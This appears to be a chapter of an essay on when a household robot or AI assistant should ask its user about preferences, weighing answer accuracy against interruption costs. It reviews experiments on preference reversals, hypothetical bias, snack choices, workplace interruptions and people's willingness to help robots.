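Slovic ran one of these experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein in a Las Vegas casino. People chose between two bets. One gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. They then named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% set a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to set a price by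 starting from the amount they could win and lowering it too little.

Economists tried to get rid of these reversals with larger payoffs and clearer instructions, but mostly failed. The reversals disappeared only in markets where people made the same choices repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

The effect also appears outside gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

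The gamblers contradicted themselves even with real bets in front of them, so being in the situation doesn't ensure consistent answers. Asking Alice "Apple or cherry?" and "How much would you pay for each?" could produce different rankings, whether she is asked in January or in July. But Slovic applies this account mainly to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. Alice has eaten a lot of pies, so her taste in fillings is probably more settled than her views on a new kitchen.

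A preference that someone forms while making one decision may also be short-lived. In experiments that Simon (2008) describes, people's preferences shifted as they made a decision, then returned to where they had started. The shift had disappeared after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If Alice sounds very keen on cherries while choosing tonight's pie, the robot shouldn't assume that she will be as keen next week. This weakens one of the main reasons to ask early, which was that the robot could reuse her answers.

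### Answers with nothing at stake

Economists have found that people usually say they would pay more for something than people do pay when the money is real. They call this overstatement *hypothetical bias*.

In 2001, List and Gallet reviewed 29 studies and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, rechecked that review and found 16 apparent coding errors, though correcting them didn't change its main conclusions. They then collected 28 studies that each used the same method to get the hypothetical and the real amounts. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to real amounts was 1.35, so people who said they would pay $13.50 would typically pay $10. The mean was 2.60, because a few ratios were very large.

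If Alice overstates everything by the same proportion, the robot will still pick the right filling, because her ranking stays the same. It will go wrong when it compares her answer with something real, such as an actual wait. She might say in January that she would wait 27 minutes longer for a cherry pie, when she would wait only 20. The robot could divide her answers by 1.35, but the ratio of what people say to what they do varies so much between studies that this correction might be far off for her.

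Murphy and colleagues found a smaller gap when people chose between options or said yes or no to a price than when they had to come up with a figure. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies and also found a smaller gap when people were given choices, thought their answers would have consequences, were warned about the bias, or were asked afterwards how certain they were. The robot can do all of this in January. It can ask "Apple or cherry?" instead of "How much do you like cherries?", and tell her that it will bake whichever she picks. If the trouble is that nothing depends on the answer, the robot can fix that without waiting until July.

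### A snack next week or a snack now

In the most relevant experiment on timing, Read and van Leeuwen (1998, *Predicting Hunger*) offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. People chose apples, bananas, crisps, nuts, Mars bars or Snickers bars for the researchers to bring in a week. When the researchers came back, they let everyone choose again, without mentioning the earlier choice.

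A week ahead, about half the people chose an unhealthy snack, but on the day 83% did. Of the 99 who had asked for fruit, 70 switched to something unhealthy, while only 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. The advance choice matched the kind of snack the person chose on the day for 125 of the 200 people (62.5%), and it could not have matched the exact snack more often than that.

Part of the trouble was that people found it hard to imagine being in a different state, so they allowed for their future hunger only partly. The researchers made some visits just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people were hungry. Among those who would be hungry when their snack arrived, 78% of people who were also hungry when they first chose picked an unhealthy one, compared with 56% of those who had just had lunch.

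However, this can't explain all of the switching. Among people who had just eaten lunch both times, and so didn't need to imagine a different level of hunger, the share choosing an unhealthy snack still rose from 26% to 70%.

Read and van Leeuwen explain this with a model in which people give extra weight to whatever happens right away. Suppose an apple is worth 25 to someone as they eat it and 200 later on, because it is good for them, while a chocolate bar is worth 100 at each time. Suppose also that they count anything in the future at half its value. The comparison then depends on when they choose:

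| | Apple | Chocolate bar |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing now | 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 | 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 |
| Choosing a week ahead | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |

On this account, someone who asks for an apple a week ahead may know that they will want chocolate when the time comes, but would still rather have the apple. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. The advance answer might then be the one the person endorses, while the answer on the day reflects a passing temptation. Other things besides hunger can distort an answer given on the spot. Slovic lists time pressure and the framing of the question among the things that shape a choice, and someone who has just come home to a half-made dinner may well be in a hurry.

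So whether an early answer is worth having depends on what the assistant is trying to match. Suppose an assistant has to bring each of these 200 people a snack, scoring 10 for the right kind and 4 for the wrong kind, as with the pies.

| What counts as the right kind | Bring everyone an unhealthy snack | Follow the advance answer | Follow the answer on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person chose on the day | 8.98 | 7.75 | 10 |
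| What the person chose a week ahead | 7.03 | 10 | 7.75 |

If the assistant is meant to match what people choose on the day, following their advance answers is worse than ignoring them. Even an assistant that knew how unreliable the answers were would gain nothing from them. Most people who had asked for fruit went on to choose something unhealthy, so it would bring everyone an unhealthy snack whatever they had said. But if the aim is to respect what people had planned, the assistant should follow the advance answers, and asking again on the day makes things worse.

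More data on accuracy can't show which of these aims is right. Alice could decide for her own robot by telling it, for example, to stick to her diet even if she comes home hungry and asks for something else.

The experiment may exaggerate how often people would change their minds. Many of them felt they ought to take the snack they had originally picked, and the researchers reminded them that they could have anything. Even so, the earlier choice seems to have had some influence. Among people who had just eaten lunch when they received the snack, 30% took fruit if they had also first chosen after lunch, compared with 18% if they had first chosen while hungry. Read and van Leeuwen noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so the finding is tentative. If it is right, asking Alice in advance could change what she later wants.

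### Making early questions easier to answer

Roboticists have studied how to ask questions that people can answer well, even before a task starts. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues give the example of a robot that needs to know how fast to move when it picks up plates. The right speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. The robot could split that range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but nobody could tell the difference.

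Suppose, in the user model from the last section, that a person wants a speed of 3 metres per second and scores each option 1 point lower for every metre per second it differs from that. Offered 4.9 or 5.1, they pick the better speed with probability 0.55. Offered 2 or 8, they pick it with probability 0.98. Averaged over all the speeds they might want, the second, easier question gives about 0.76 bits of information and the first about 0.007.

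Bıyık and colleagues compared questions chosen for information gain with questions chosen for volume removal, an older method that can show people two identical runs. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. For each robot, a person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier for all three robots. For the car and the tossing robot, they also preferred the behaviour that the program learned from those questions. The researchers couldn't count wrong answers, because they didn't know what people wanted. In simulations, where they did know, the information-gain questions led to fewer mistakes, especially early on.

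People can also answer better if they know what the robot is unsure about. Merker and colleagues, whose program starts over on features that people neglected in their demonstrations, tested this by having twelve people compare simulated runs of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. In half of the conditions, participants saw a message naming the feature the robot was unsure about, such as the distance to a laptop, with a request to focus on it. Separately, the program used its better starting belief to choose the questions in half of the conditions. Each person tried all four combinations, with ten questions for each of two tasks.

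After ten questions, the program had learned a better reward function if it had either the better starting belief or the message, and the best one if it had both. The average improvement was 5.8 times its standard deviation across people with both, 1.4 times with the better starting belief alone, and 1.6 times with the message alone. The message also made the questions easier to answer, and people rated their workload at about 17 out of 100 with it and 25 without it. But they didn't clearly prefer having the message. One person wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

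These are large effects for such a small group, but the researchers had given everyone the goal, which was to keep the cup upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. The experiment therefore shows that people can convey a goal they have been given, which is easier than working out what they want. In simulations, the message also stopped helping after a few questions if the program was unsure about only one feature. Answers about only the laptop don't show how much it matters compared with everything else.

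An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that seeing the consequences isn't always enough. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu had twelve people correct a real robot arm's behaviour by guiding it by hand. Before making corrections, each person sometimes watched the arm carry out what it had learned so far and sometimes read a message naming the feature it was unsure about. People often misjudged which feature was the problem after watching the arm, but overwhelmingly concentrated on the right one after reading the message.

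The quality of the learned behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 after people read the message, but fell by 0.016 after they watched the arm and by 0.018 when they had no guidance. Most of the gain arose because the program, when using the demonstrations, could assume that people who had read the message were attending to the named feature. When the researchers applied the same assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

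So a robot that has to ask Alice in January should show her specific options she can easily tell apart, and tell her what it is trying to find out. "I know you like a sweet pie, but I'm not sure about the fruit" is a better start than "What do you like?"

### How much would better answers be worth?

None of these experiments had an assistant ask people about the same preference both before and during a task. Read and van Leeuwen come closest, but their participants were only choosing a snack, with no work under way that an answer could change. In the robot experiments, people answered every question before the robot used the final reward function. There is good evidence that the form of a question matters and that people's choices change over a week, but we can still only guess how much more accurately Alice would answer in the kitchen than an hour earlier.

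It is easier to calculate how much an improvement would be worth. With the three pies, the robot expects 7 points if it guesses, and 4 + 6a if it acts on replies that are right with probability a. If errors are again split evenly between the other two fillings, the question is therefore worth

6a − 3

as long as a is at least 0.56. An answer as unreliable as the advance snack choices, at 62.5%, would be worth 0.75 points. Every extra 10 percentage points of accuracy adds 0.6.

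Suppose Alice's answer would be right 70% of the time if the robot asked before starting and 90% of the time if it asked in the kitchen. The early answer is worth 1.2 points and the later one 2.4. If asking loses 0.5 points either way, the robot gains 0.7 by asking early and 1.9 by asking later, so it should wait unless there is more than a 63% chance that it won't be able to reach her later. If both answers were equally accurate, even a small chance of not reaching her then would be a reason to ask early.

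The improvement in accuracy is worth 1.2 points, so asking Alice in the kitchen is a mistake if it burdens her by over 1.2 points more than asking at breakfast. She might be happy to talk about pies over breakfast, but be on the phone or helping a child with homework when the crust is ready.

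## What does an interruption cost the person?

Suppose Alice is adding up receipts at the kitchen table when the robot asks her about the filling. She needs a few seconds to answer and a few more to find her place again. She may also get the total wrong or feel harassed for a while afterwards. Researchers have measured all four effects, mostly by interrupting people at computers. The effects don't always occur together, so a robot that only timed Alice might miss the harm its question had done.

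### In the middle of a job or between jobs

In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) gave 50 people a series of computer jobs that each took about half a minute, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. Every so often, a window covered the work with another task, either choosing a headline for a news story or deciding whether to trade some shares. The window appeared about halfway through a job for half the people and between jobs for the other half. Both groups had the same amount to do, so only the timing differed.

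People took between 15 and 28 seconds on average to deal with the window. When it appeared in the middle of a task, the task itself also took longer. Addition took 7.6 seconds (24%) longer than it did without an interruption, but filling in a form took only one second longer. People who saw the window between tasks didn't slow down measurably. Overall, though, the two groups took about the same time on their tasks, because people's speeds varied too much for a few seconds to make a visible difference.

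The other effects were easier to see:

| | Window in the middle of a job | Window between jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per job | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Annoyance (scale of 1 to 25) | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Rise in anxiety during the session (scale of 20 to 80) | 11.7 | 6.3 |

The people who saw the window in the middle of jobs made more errors than those who saw it between jobs. This was true even of the jobs they finished without interruption, and they made no more errors on the interrupted jobs than on those. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people held back some of their attention because they expected another interruption. If so, an assistant that might interrupt at any moment does some harm even when it stays quiet.

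In real work, it is harder to tell where one job ends and the next begins. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and note where each step ended. They predicted that the best time to interrupt would be between two steps that most viewers had recognised, and the worst in the middle of a step that viewers disagreed about. Sixteen other people then edited documents, summarised videos and searched for publications while a news quiz occasionally filled the screen.

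People were 56% more annoyed when the quiz appeared at the predicted worst moments than at the best ones, and they rated the program as less respectful of their work. At the best moments, the quiz was not significantly more annoying than no interruption at all, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a small difference. Timing had no detectable effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly people resumed them, but the software recorded times only to the nearest second. Powers and Scerbo (2023), in *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, also look for good moments, combining the same theory of how people divide up events with a formal breakdown of the task.

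### Faster work and more stress

People sometimes finish their work sooner when someone keeps interrupting them. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) describes an experiment in which 48 people, most of them students at German universities, played a personnel manager answering emails after a holiday. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. The supervisor asked about personnel matters in one of these rounds and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

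| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Average errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (scale of 1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The minutes in the table don't include the time people spent answering the supervisor. When the questions were on the same topic, people spent 11% less time on the emails and wrote 7% fewer words, so shorter emails account for only part of the difference. Mark and colleagues think people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose. The people interrupted also felt more stress, frustration and time pressure, a harm that an employer looking only at the emails would not see. Each round lasted only about 20 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether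 anyone could keep this up all day.

Unlike Bailey and Konstan, Mark and colleagues found no increase in errors. But they counted slips such as typos and misspelled names, whereas Bailey and Konstan counted wrong answers. Interrupted people may still type quickly and accurately while making worse decisions.

Questions about the topic a person was already working on were about as stressful as questions on other topics, so an assistant shouldn't assume that staying on topic will make its question less of a burden.

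Averages also hide rare mistakes that do enormous damage. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew who were going through their checks before leaving Detroit when an air traffic controller called with new taxiing instructions. Afterwards they didn't go back to the checklist, and they took off without setting the flaps properly. The plane crashed.

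### Does it take 23 minutes to recover?

Office workers often stay away from their work for much longer than an interruption requires. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, recorded what 27 people at Microsoft did on their computers over two weeks. They received about four email alerts an hour and switched to their email within 15 seconds after 41% of them. They then took an average of 9.5 minutes to return to any of the programs they had left. If they had responded to the alert at once, they needed another 16.5 minutes on average to properly resume what they had been doing. For instant messages, the two averages were 8 and 11 minutes. After 27% of the alerts, more than two hours passed before people returned to the window they had just been using.

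Once people had opened their email, they spent most of that time looking at other programs and reading and writing messages other than the one that set off the alert. Several told the researchers they had meant to come straight back. People returned sooner when the window they had left was still mostly visible, which suggests that some of them had forgotten about it. The logs can't show how often they would have left their work without an alert.

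The best-known number on this subject is 23 minutes. UC Irvine's *Forbes* summary, for example, gives it as the time people need to "fully regain focus". It comes from research in which Gloria Mark and her colleagues followed 36 office workers for three days each and timed everything they did. Mark told Gallup in 2006 that people resumed interrupted work after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. This average covers only the 82% of interrupted work that they resumed the same day.

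*The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008), a set of slides, gives the same figure of 23 minutes and adds that people worked on about two other things before they returned to the task. So they didn't spend the whole 23 minutes trying to concentrate, and some of what they did in between was presumably useful. They also caused about 44% of the interruptions themselves. If Alice takes ten seconds to answer the robot's question, it would be wrong to count another 23 minutes as lost.

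### Four ways to interrupt someone

McFarlane compares four ways of deciding when an interruption reaches a person. His example is someone steering a drone while eight software agents watch for events that could affect its mission.

- *Immediate*: an agent that finds something makes the operator stop steering and deal with it.
- *Negotiated*: the agent announces that it has something, and the operator decides when to look, or whether to look at all.
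- *Mediated*: the agents report to another program, such as a digital assistant, which decides when to pass their messages on.
- *Scheduled*: the agents may interrupt only at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

McFarlane tested the four methods on 36 people, who played a computer game while a matching task interrupted them. Negotiated interruptions worked best overall. Immediate ones were better only when it was critical to deal with the interruption even slightly sooner.

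For the pie robot, a phone call is close to an immediate interruption, and a text is a negotiated one. Alice knows how busy she is, so if she picks when to reply, the robot doesn't have to guess. She can also get her work to a point that is easy to come back to. Iqbal and Horvitz saw people doing this. When people didn't respond to an email alert at once, they completed paragraphs faster than usual before switching, at 1.17 a minute instead of 0.78. The robot should still call if the answer can't wait.

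Each of the other methods has a drawback. A negotiated interruption makes the person deal with an announcement as well as the question, which is hardly worthwhile for a question that takes two seconds. A mediator can make bad choices, so someone has to supervise it. A schedule delays urgent questions, although it might let people stop expecting interruptions between scheduled times. McFarlane cites earlier research in which unpredictable interruptions that people couldn't control caused stress and could make them perform worse afterwards.

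### Predicting how busy someone is

A mediator has to estimate how much an interruption would bother the person at that moment. Horvitz, who designed the thresholds for LookOut, spent several years on this problem with colleagues at Microsoft. Achloptas and Horvitz describe the approach in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*.

In one study, researchers filmed two colleagues in their offices for five hours each. The two later watched the recordings and marked when an interruption would have bothered them a little, moderately or a lot. They also said how many dollars they would pay to avoid an alert at each level. A program then learned to predict the level from signs it could detect by itself, including what the person was doing on the computer, meetings in their calendar, and sounds and movement in the office.

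Since the program can't be sure of the state, it works out an expected price. Suppose Alice gives these prices for avoiding a question:

| Alice's state | Price to avoid a question | Probability during a meeting | Probability just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | $2.50 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Fairly busy | $1.00 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Free | $0.25 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Expected price | | $1.98 | $0.70 |

The robot still needs to convert dollars into the points it uses to score pies. Suppose Alice would pay $6 more for the pie she wants than for one of the others. Those two pies differ by 6 points, so a point is worth $1. Her answer about the filling is worth 3 points, as before. Asking during the meeting therefore leaves a gain of about 1 point, and asking just after it leaves 2.3. Both are better than guessing, but the robot should wait for the meeting to end if it can do so without delaying dinner.

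### How much of this is guesswork?

The robot could also estimate the cost from measured times instead of asking Alice for prices. Suppose an hour of her time is worth $30. In Bailey and Konstan's experiment, someone doing addition spent about 20 seconds on the window and lost another 7.6 seconds on the sum, which comes to 23 cents. In Iqbal and Horvitz's logs, someone who responded at once to an email alert took about 26 minutes to get back to work, which comes to $13. If a point is worth $1 and Alice's answer is worth 3 points, the robot should call her if the interruption costs 23 cents and guess if it costs $13.

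Neither figure is right. The first leaves out stress and comes from jobs lasting half a minute, where people had little to forget. The second counts everything people did before returning as wasted time caused by the alert. An AI agent's question may also take longer to answer than a news quiz, because the person may first have to work out what the agent has been doing.

Alice's own prices cover lost time, errors and annoyance together. Hypothetical bias may inflate them, but if she exaggerates by the same proportion for interruptions and for pies, the exaggerations cancel out when the robot converts dollars into points. A bigger problem is that she may not know how much interruptions affect her. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people spent longer on alerts and what followed than they realised, so the prices people give may be too low.

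With so much uncertainty, the robot should check whether its decision would change if the true loss from asking were, for example, half or twice its estimate. Suppose Alice's answer is worth 3 points. If the robot estimates that asking will lose 0.7 points, it should ask, because even twice that loss is only 1.4. If it estimates a loss of 1.98, twice that is 3.96, which is more than the answer is worth, so the robot has more reason to wait for a better moment.

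### Holding a question for a break

An assistant that waits for a busy person to become free may not have to wait long. Achloptas and Horvitz looked at the records of 113 Microsoft employees who used a telephone system that sent calls to voicemail when they were busy. Over three working days, busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average. Because the spells varied in length and a message is more likely to arrive during a long one, a message that arrived at a random point in a spell would wait about 53 seconds on average for it to end.

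These people had set their own rules for what counted as busy, based on which program they were using and whether someone was talking in the office. Opening a different program for a moment could end a busy spell, even if the person was still thinking about the same problem, so the figures probably overstate how often people were available. In the filming study, the busiest spells averaged 21 seconds for one person and 202 seconds for the other, so an assistant would need to learn about each person separately.

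To decide how long to hold a question, the robot can compare what another minute's delay would lose with what it could save:

hold while: loss per minute of delay < chance per minute that the person becomes free × extra loss from asking while they are busy

Suppose Alice is busy, and each minute there is a 10% chance that she becomes free. Asking her while she is busy loses 2.25 points more than asking when she is free, so waiting a minute saves about 0.22 points on average. If a minute's delay loses 0.02 points, the robot should wait, and it should keep waiting until she is free as long as these numbers stay the same.

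The robot needs a limit on how long it holds a question if the loss from waiting will suddenly increase. Suppose it has to buy the fruit from a shop that closes at half past five. Without an answer it will have to guess, which loses 3 points on average, while interrupting Alice when she is busy loses 2.5. The robot should hold the question until the last moment when it can still call her and reach the shop in time, then call even if she is busy.

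## How many questions will people accept from a robot or an assistant?

When the robot calls, Alice may answer, say she is busy or let the phone ring. If it has already called three times that day, she may be less willing to help. How many questions people will answer depends on what else they are doing, how helpful they tend to be, and whether the questions seem worth answering. Studies of robots and programming assistants don't support a general limit, such as three questions per task.

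### A robot that asks at every turn

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach simple concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon. A person put one paper shape on top of another and told Simon whether they made, for example, a "house" (a pink triangle on a square). Simon kept track of every rule that fitted the examples so far. When it asked a question, it requested an arrangement for which these rules gave answers split as evenly as possible between yes and no.

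Each person taught four concepts, and Simon behaved differently each time:

- It never asked.
- It asked after every example.
- It asked only if the last example had taught it nothing, or if at least 80% of the possible arrangements would teach it nothing.
- It asked only when the person said, "Do you have any questions?"

When Simon never asked questions, only six of the 24 people taught it exactly the right rule. It learned better with each of the three ways of asking, and the researchers found no significant difference among them. Everyone taught the silent version first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

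People did have preferences, though. Some found it easy to teach a robot that asked after every example, and one liked not having to think. Others felt bombarded or felt they had only a minor role. When people had to choose between a robot that decided when to ask and one that asked only when invited, two-thirds chose the one that asked only when invited. Its main drawback was that people sometimes forgot to invite questions.

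People answered the largest share of Simon's questions when it asked every time, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to answer a larger share when it asked fewer. One likely reason is that Simon could ask people to swap only one shape at a time, so it sometimes needed two requests to get a useful arrangement, and the first could be pointless. These pointless requests made up a larger share of the questions when Simon asked less often, and people were good at spotting them. People who had been in charge from the start may also have been reluctant to let Simon take over.

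The questions didn't save time either. People underestimated how much the questioning robot had learned, so they kept teaching after it had finished learning. They overestimated how much the silent robot had learned and stopped too early. Simon could have saved them some time by saying when it had nothing left to learn.

These people had no other work to do, so a question didn't interrupt anything. Alice might feel bombarded much sooner if she were adding up receipts.

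### Questions that seem worth answering

A later experiment in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compared three kinds of question. Eighteen people showed the robot Simon how to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink. Simon then asked two questions about each task.

| Kind of question | People who thought it the smartest | People who thought it the easiest | Seconds for Simon to ask | Seconds to answer |
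|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 3 | 10 | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 2 | 3 | 7.4 | 24.1 |
| "Can I pour at different heights?" | 13 | 5 | 9.6 | 7.2 |

Most people thought the general question about heights was the smartest kind. The differences in ease could have been due to chance, and the researchers used each kind of question for only one task, so the task may have affected the ratings. But just counting questions is misleading, because giving another demonstration took people about seven times as long as saying whether an attempt was right.

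Several people liked questions they could answer with yes or no. But a plain "yes" can leave out something important. One person said yes to a way of pouring cereal that would work only if the box was full, but didn't mention that condition until the survey afterwards.

Cakmak and Thomaz also studied how people ask questions when they are the learners. Twelve people watched videos of four unfamiliar tasks and could ask the experimenter questions. They asked about 41 questions each in about 25 minutes, or one every 37 seconds. The researchers had encouraged questions and required at least three per task, but people asked more than three times that minimum. Of these questions, 82% were about a general feature of the task and 81% were yes/no questions.

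In *Ask or Tell*, Osborn Popp and Gureckis had people teach a student to build a tower of coloured blocks. The teachers could ask what the student knew or give instructions. They favoured asking even when it had an economic cost, and they asked more when they were less certain what the student knew. An assistant that copied them might ask more than the answers were worth. The experiment measured teachers' preference for asking, and people's willingness to answer may be quite different.

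A useful question can still seem bad to the person answering it. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz argued in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* that a robot's questions help its teacher by showing what the robot is unsure about, but the results of their pilot study were less simple than they expected.

A robot's question can mislead a person about what the robot already knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn as much as possible about height, it shows its owner one movement that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and never puts them down. The owner naturally concludes that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go. The pie robot would make the same mistake if it already knew that Alice wanted apple and asked her to choose between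 an apple pie with a lattice top and a cherry pie with a plain one.

Habibian and colleagues' program estimates what a person will infer from each question. It works out how the robot would behave under each candidate reward that is still likely, then calculates the average and spread of each feature across these behaviours. In the dish example, the distance from the stack might have an average of 0 and a spread of 0 because the robot is sure about it, while the height might have an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. A question conveys what the robot is sure and unsure about well if both options stack the dishes correctly and differ only in height.

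However, if the robot chooses its questions only to convey what it knows, it may offer two heights so similar that it learns nothing from the answer. The program therefore balances conveying what the robot knows with learning what the person wants. It might show one movement that stays low throughout and another that starts high but comes down to stack the dishes.

In simulations and studies with people, questions chosen to inform both the robot and people taught the robot as quickly as the standard methods did, and people could also tell what it had learned. When questions were chosen only to inform the robot, people learned no more about its progress than they did from random questions, and questions chosen only to inform people were no better than random ones for teaching the robot.

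### What office workers say and what they do

Alice will get a pie in return for her answers, but a robot in an office building often has to ask people who gain little by helping. The CoBot robots at Carnegie Mellon University carry messages and objects between offices, but they have no arms, so they need someone to press the lift buttons.

Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, asked 50 people whom such a robot should ask for help, and when they would be willing to help it themselves. Most thought it should look for someone at the lift before going to an office, since a person already using the lift could help with little effort. They said they would be less likely to help if they were in a meeting, or if the robot had asked them recently or often that week.

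They also disliked the idea of a wasted trip. If they walked to the lift and found nobody else there, 69% would be willing to help again within eight hours, but only 47% would if they found someone who could have helped instead. Rosenthal and Veloso designed the robot to wait at the lift first. If nobody helps, it chooses an office based on the distance, whether the person there is likely to be free, and how recently and how often it has asked them.

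These were survey answers, and people may not behave as they say they will. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, tested the effect of frequent requests in a virtual office. Each of the 140 participants played an IT administrator who went from room to room maintaining computers and sometimes met a delivery robot, which might ask them to lead it to a room. Depending on the group, the robot asked in anywhere from one in five of these meetings to all of them.

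Over 1,260 requests, people led the robot to the right room 29% of the time. They clicked "can't help" 21% of the time and ignored it 45% of the time. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h − 0.05 − 5.9b − 8.6bρ)))

Here h is how helpful the person is compared with the average, and ρ is the share of recent meetings at which the robot asked. How busy the person is, b, is the shortest time they need to reach their next task divided by the time they have. For someone of average helpfulness (h = 0), the formula gives these chances of helping:

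| How busy the person is | Robot asks at one meeting in five | Robot asks at every meeting |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit (b = 0) | 49% | 49% |
| Just enough time to help and not be late (b = 1/7) | 24% | 11% |
| Just enough time for their own task (b = 1/3) | 7% | 1% |

The survey respondents were partly right. Frequent requests put people off when they were busy but had no significant effect when they had free time, so the formula leaves out the effect of frequency for people with free time.

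People also varied widely in how likely they were to help. In their free time, someone one standard deviation less helpful than average had an 8% chance of helping, while someone one standard deviation more helpful had a 92% chance. Even when fairly busy (b = 1/7) and asked at every meeting, the more helpful person would help 58% of the time, more often than an average person with nothing else to do. A single limit on questions would therefore not suit both people.

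In a second study, with 100 people, Nanavati and colleagues had the robot decide whether to ask at each of 20 meetings. One version used the full formula and kept updating its estimate of h based on whether the person helped. The other two versions each left out part of the formula.

| What the robot took into account | Requests | Times helped | Times not helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's helpfulness, how busy they were and how often it had asked | 7.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
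| Only how busy they were and how often it had asked | 9.6 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Only the person's helpfulness | 10.4 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

The robot that used the full formula asked for help least often and got at least as much of it. It didn't find the right room significantly more often, so the clearest benefit was that it bothered people less.

A robot that learns who is helpful will keep going back to the same people. Nanavati and colleagues warn that it might ask women more than their share, since other research has found that women tend to be more willing to help, or that people expect them to be. They suggest penalising the robot for repeatedly asking the same person.

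### Programming assistants at work

Some programming assistants now offer help without being asked. They mostly make suggestions, which a programmer can ignore more easily than a question that holds up the work. But suggestions also take attention, and researchers can record what people do with them.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days while they used an assistant that suggested improvements to their code. The assistant made 229 suggestions, about three per developer per day. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions made at a boundary between pieces of work, such as after they had saved a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those made in the middle of a task, such as just after they had turned down an edit. Three suggestions a day is not many, so these developers were probably reacting more to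 the timing than to the number.

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), an assistant stepped in 398 times. Programmers engaged with it 53% of the time and ignored it 35% of the time, and it disrupted their work the other 12% of the time. They were most likely to engage just after changing several lines of code (73% of the time). The assistant also stepped in when someone wrote a comment or selected some code, as these could be signs that they wanted help. They often didn't want it, and the interruption disrupted their work.

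In many of its messages, the assistant only acknowledged that some code was complete and asked whether the programmer needed anything else. Programmers ignored about half of these messages. The answer is of little use, because a programmer who needs help can ask for it anyway.

We can't judge whether a suggestion improves the work by whether someone engages with it. Simon's teachers preferred some ways of asking to others, but Simon learned about equally well whichever way it asked.

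The longest of these studies followed people for five days. The experiments with Simon and the virtual office each lasted a single session, when a robot's questions may still have been a novelty. Some people in the virtual office helped because they wanted a change from their tasks or thought their help might improve the robot, but it never got better at finding rooms by itself. They might well have stopped helping after several weeks of giving it the same directions.

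### Answering without reading

People may also respond to frequent questions without paying attention to them. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) cites earlier research in which programmers often dismissed a tool's suggestions without reading them when it offered them too readily. Approving by habit could do more harm than dismissing by habit, because the assistant would go ahead with the person's apparent approval. None of these studies measured how often people approve by habit, but the effect on the value of a question is easy to calculate.

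Suppose the robot, still 50% sure that Alice wants apple, asks her, "Shall I make apple?" If she always reads the question and corrects the robot when it is wrong, asking is worth 3 points, as before. If she says yes without reading with probability h, it is worth

3(1 − h)

When h is 0.5, the question is worth 1.5 points, and after a "yes" the robot should be only 67% sure that she wants apple. If calling her loses 1 point, the robot should stop asking once h is above two-thirds.

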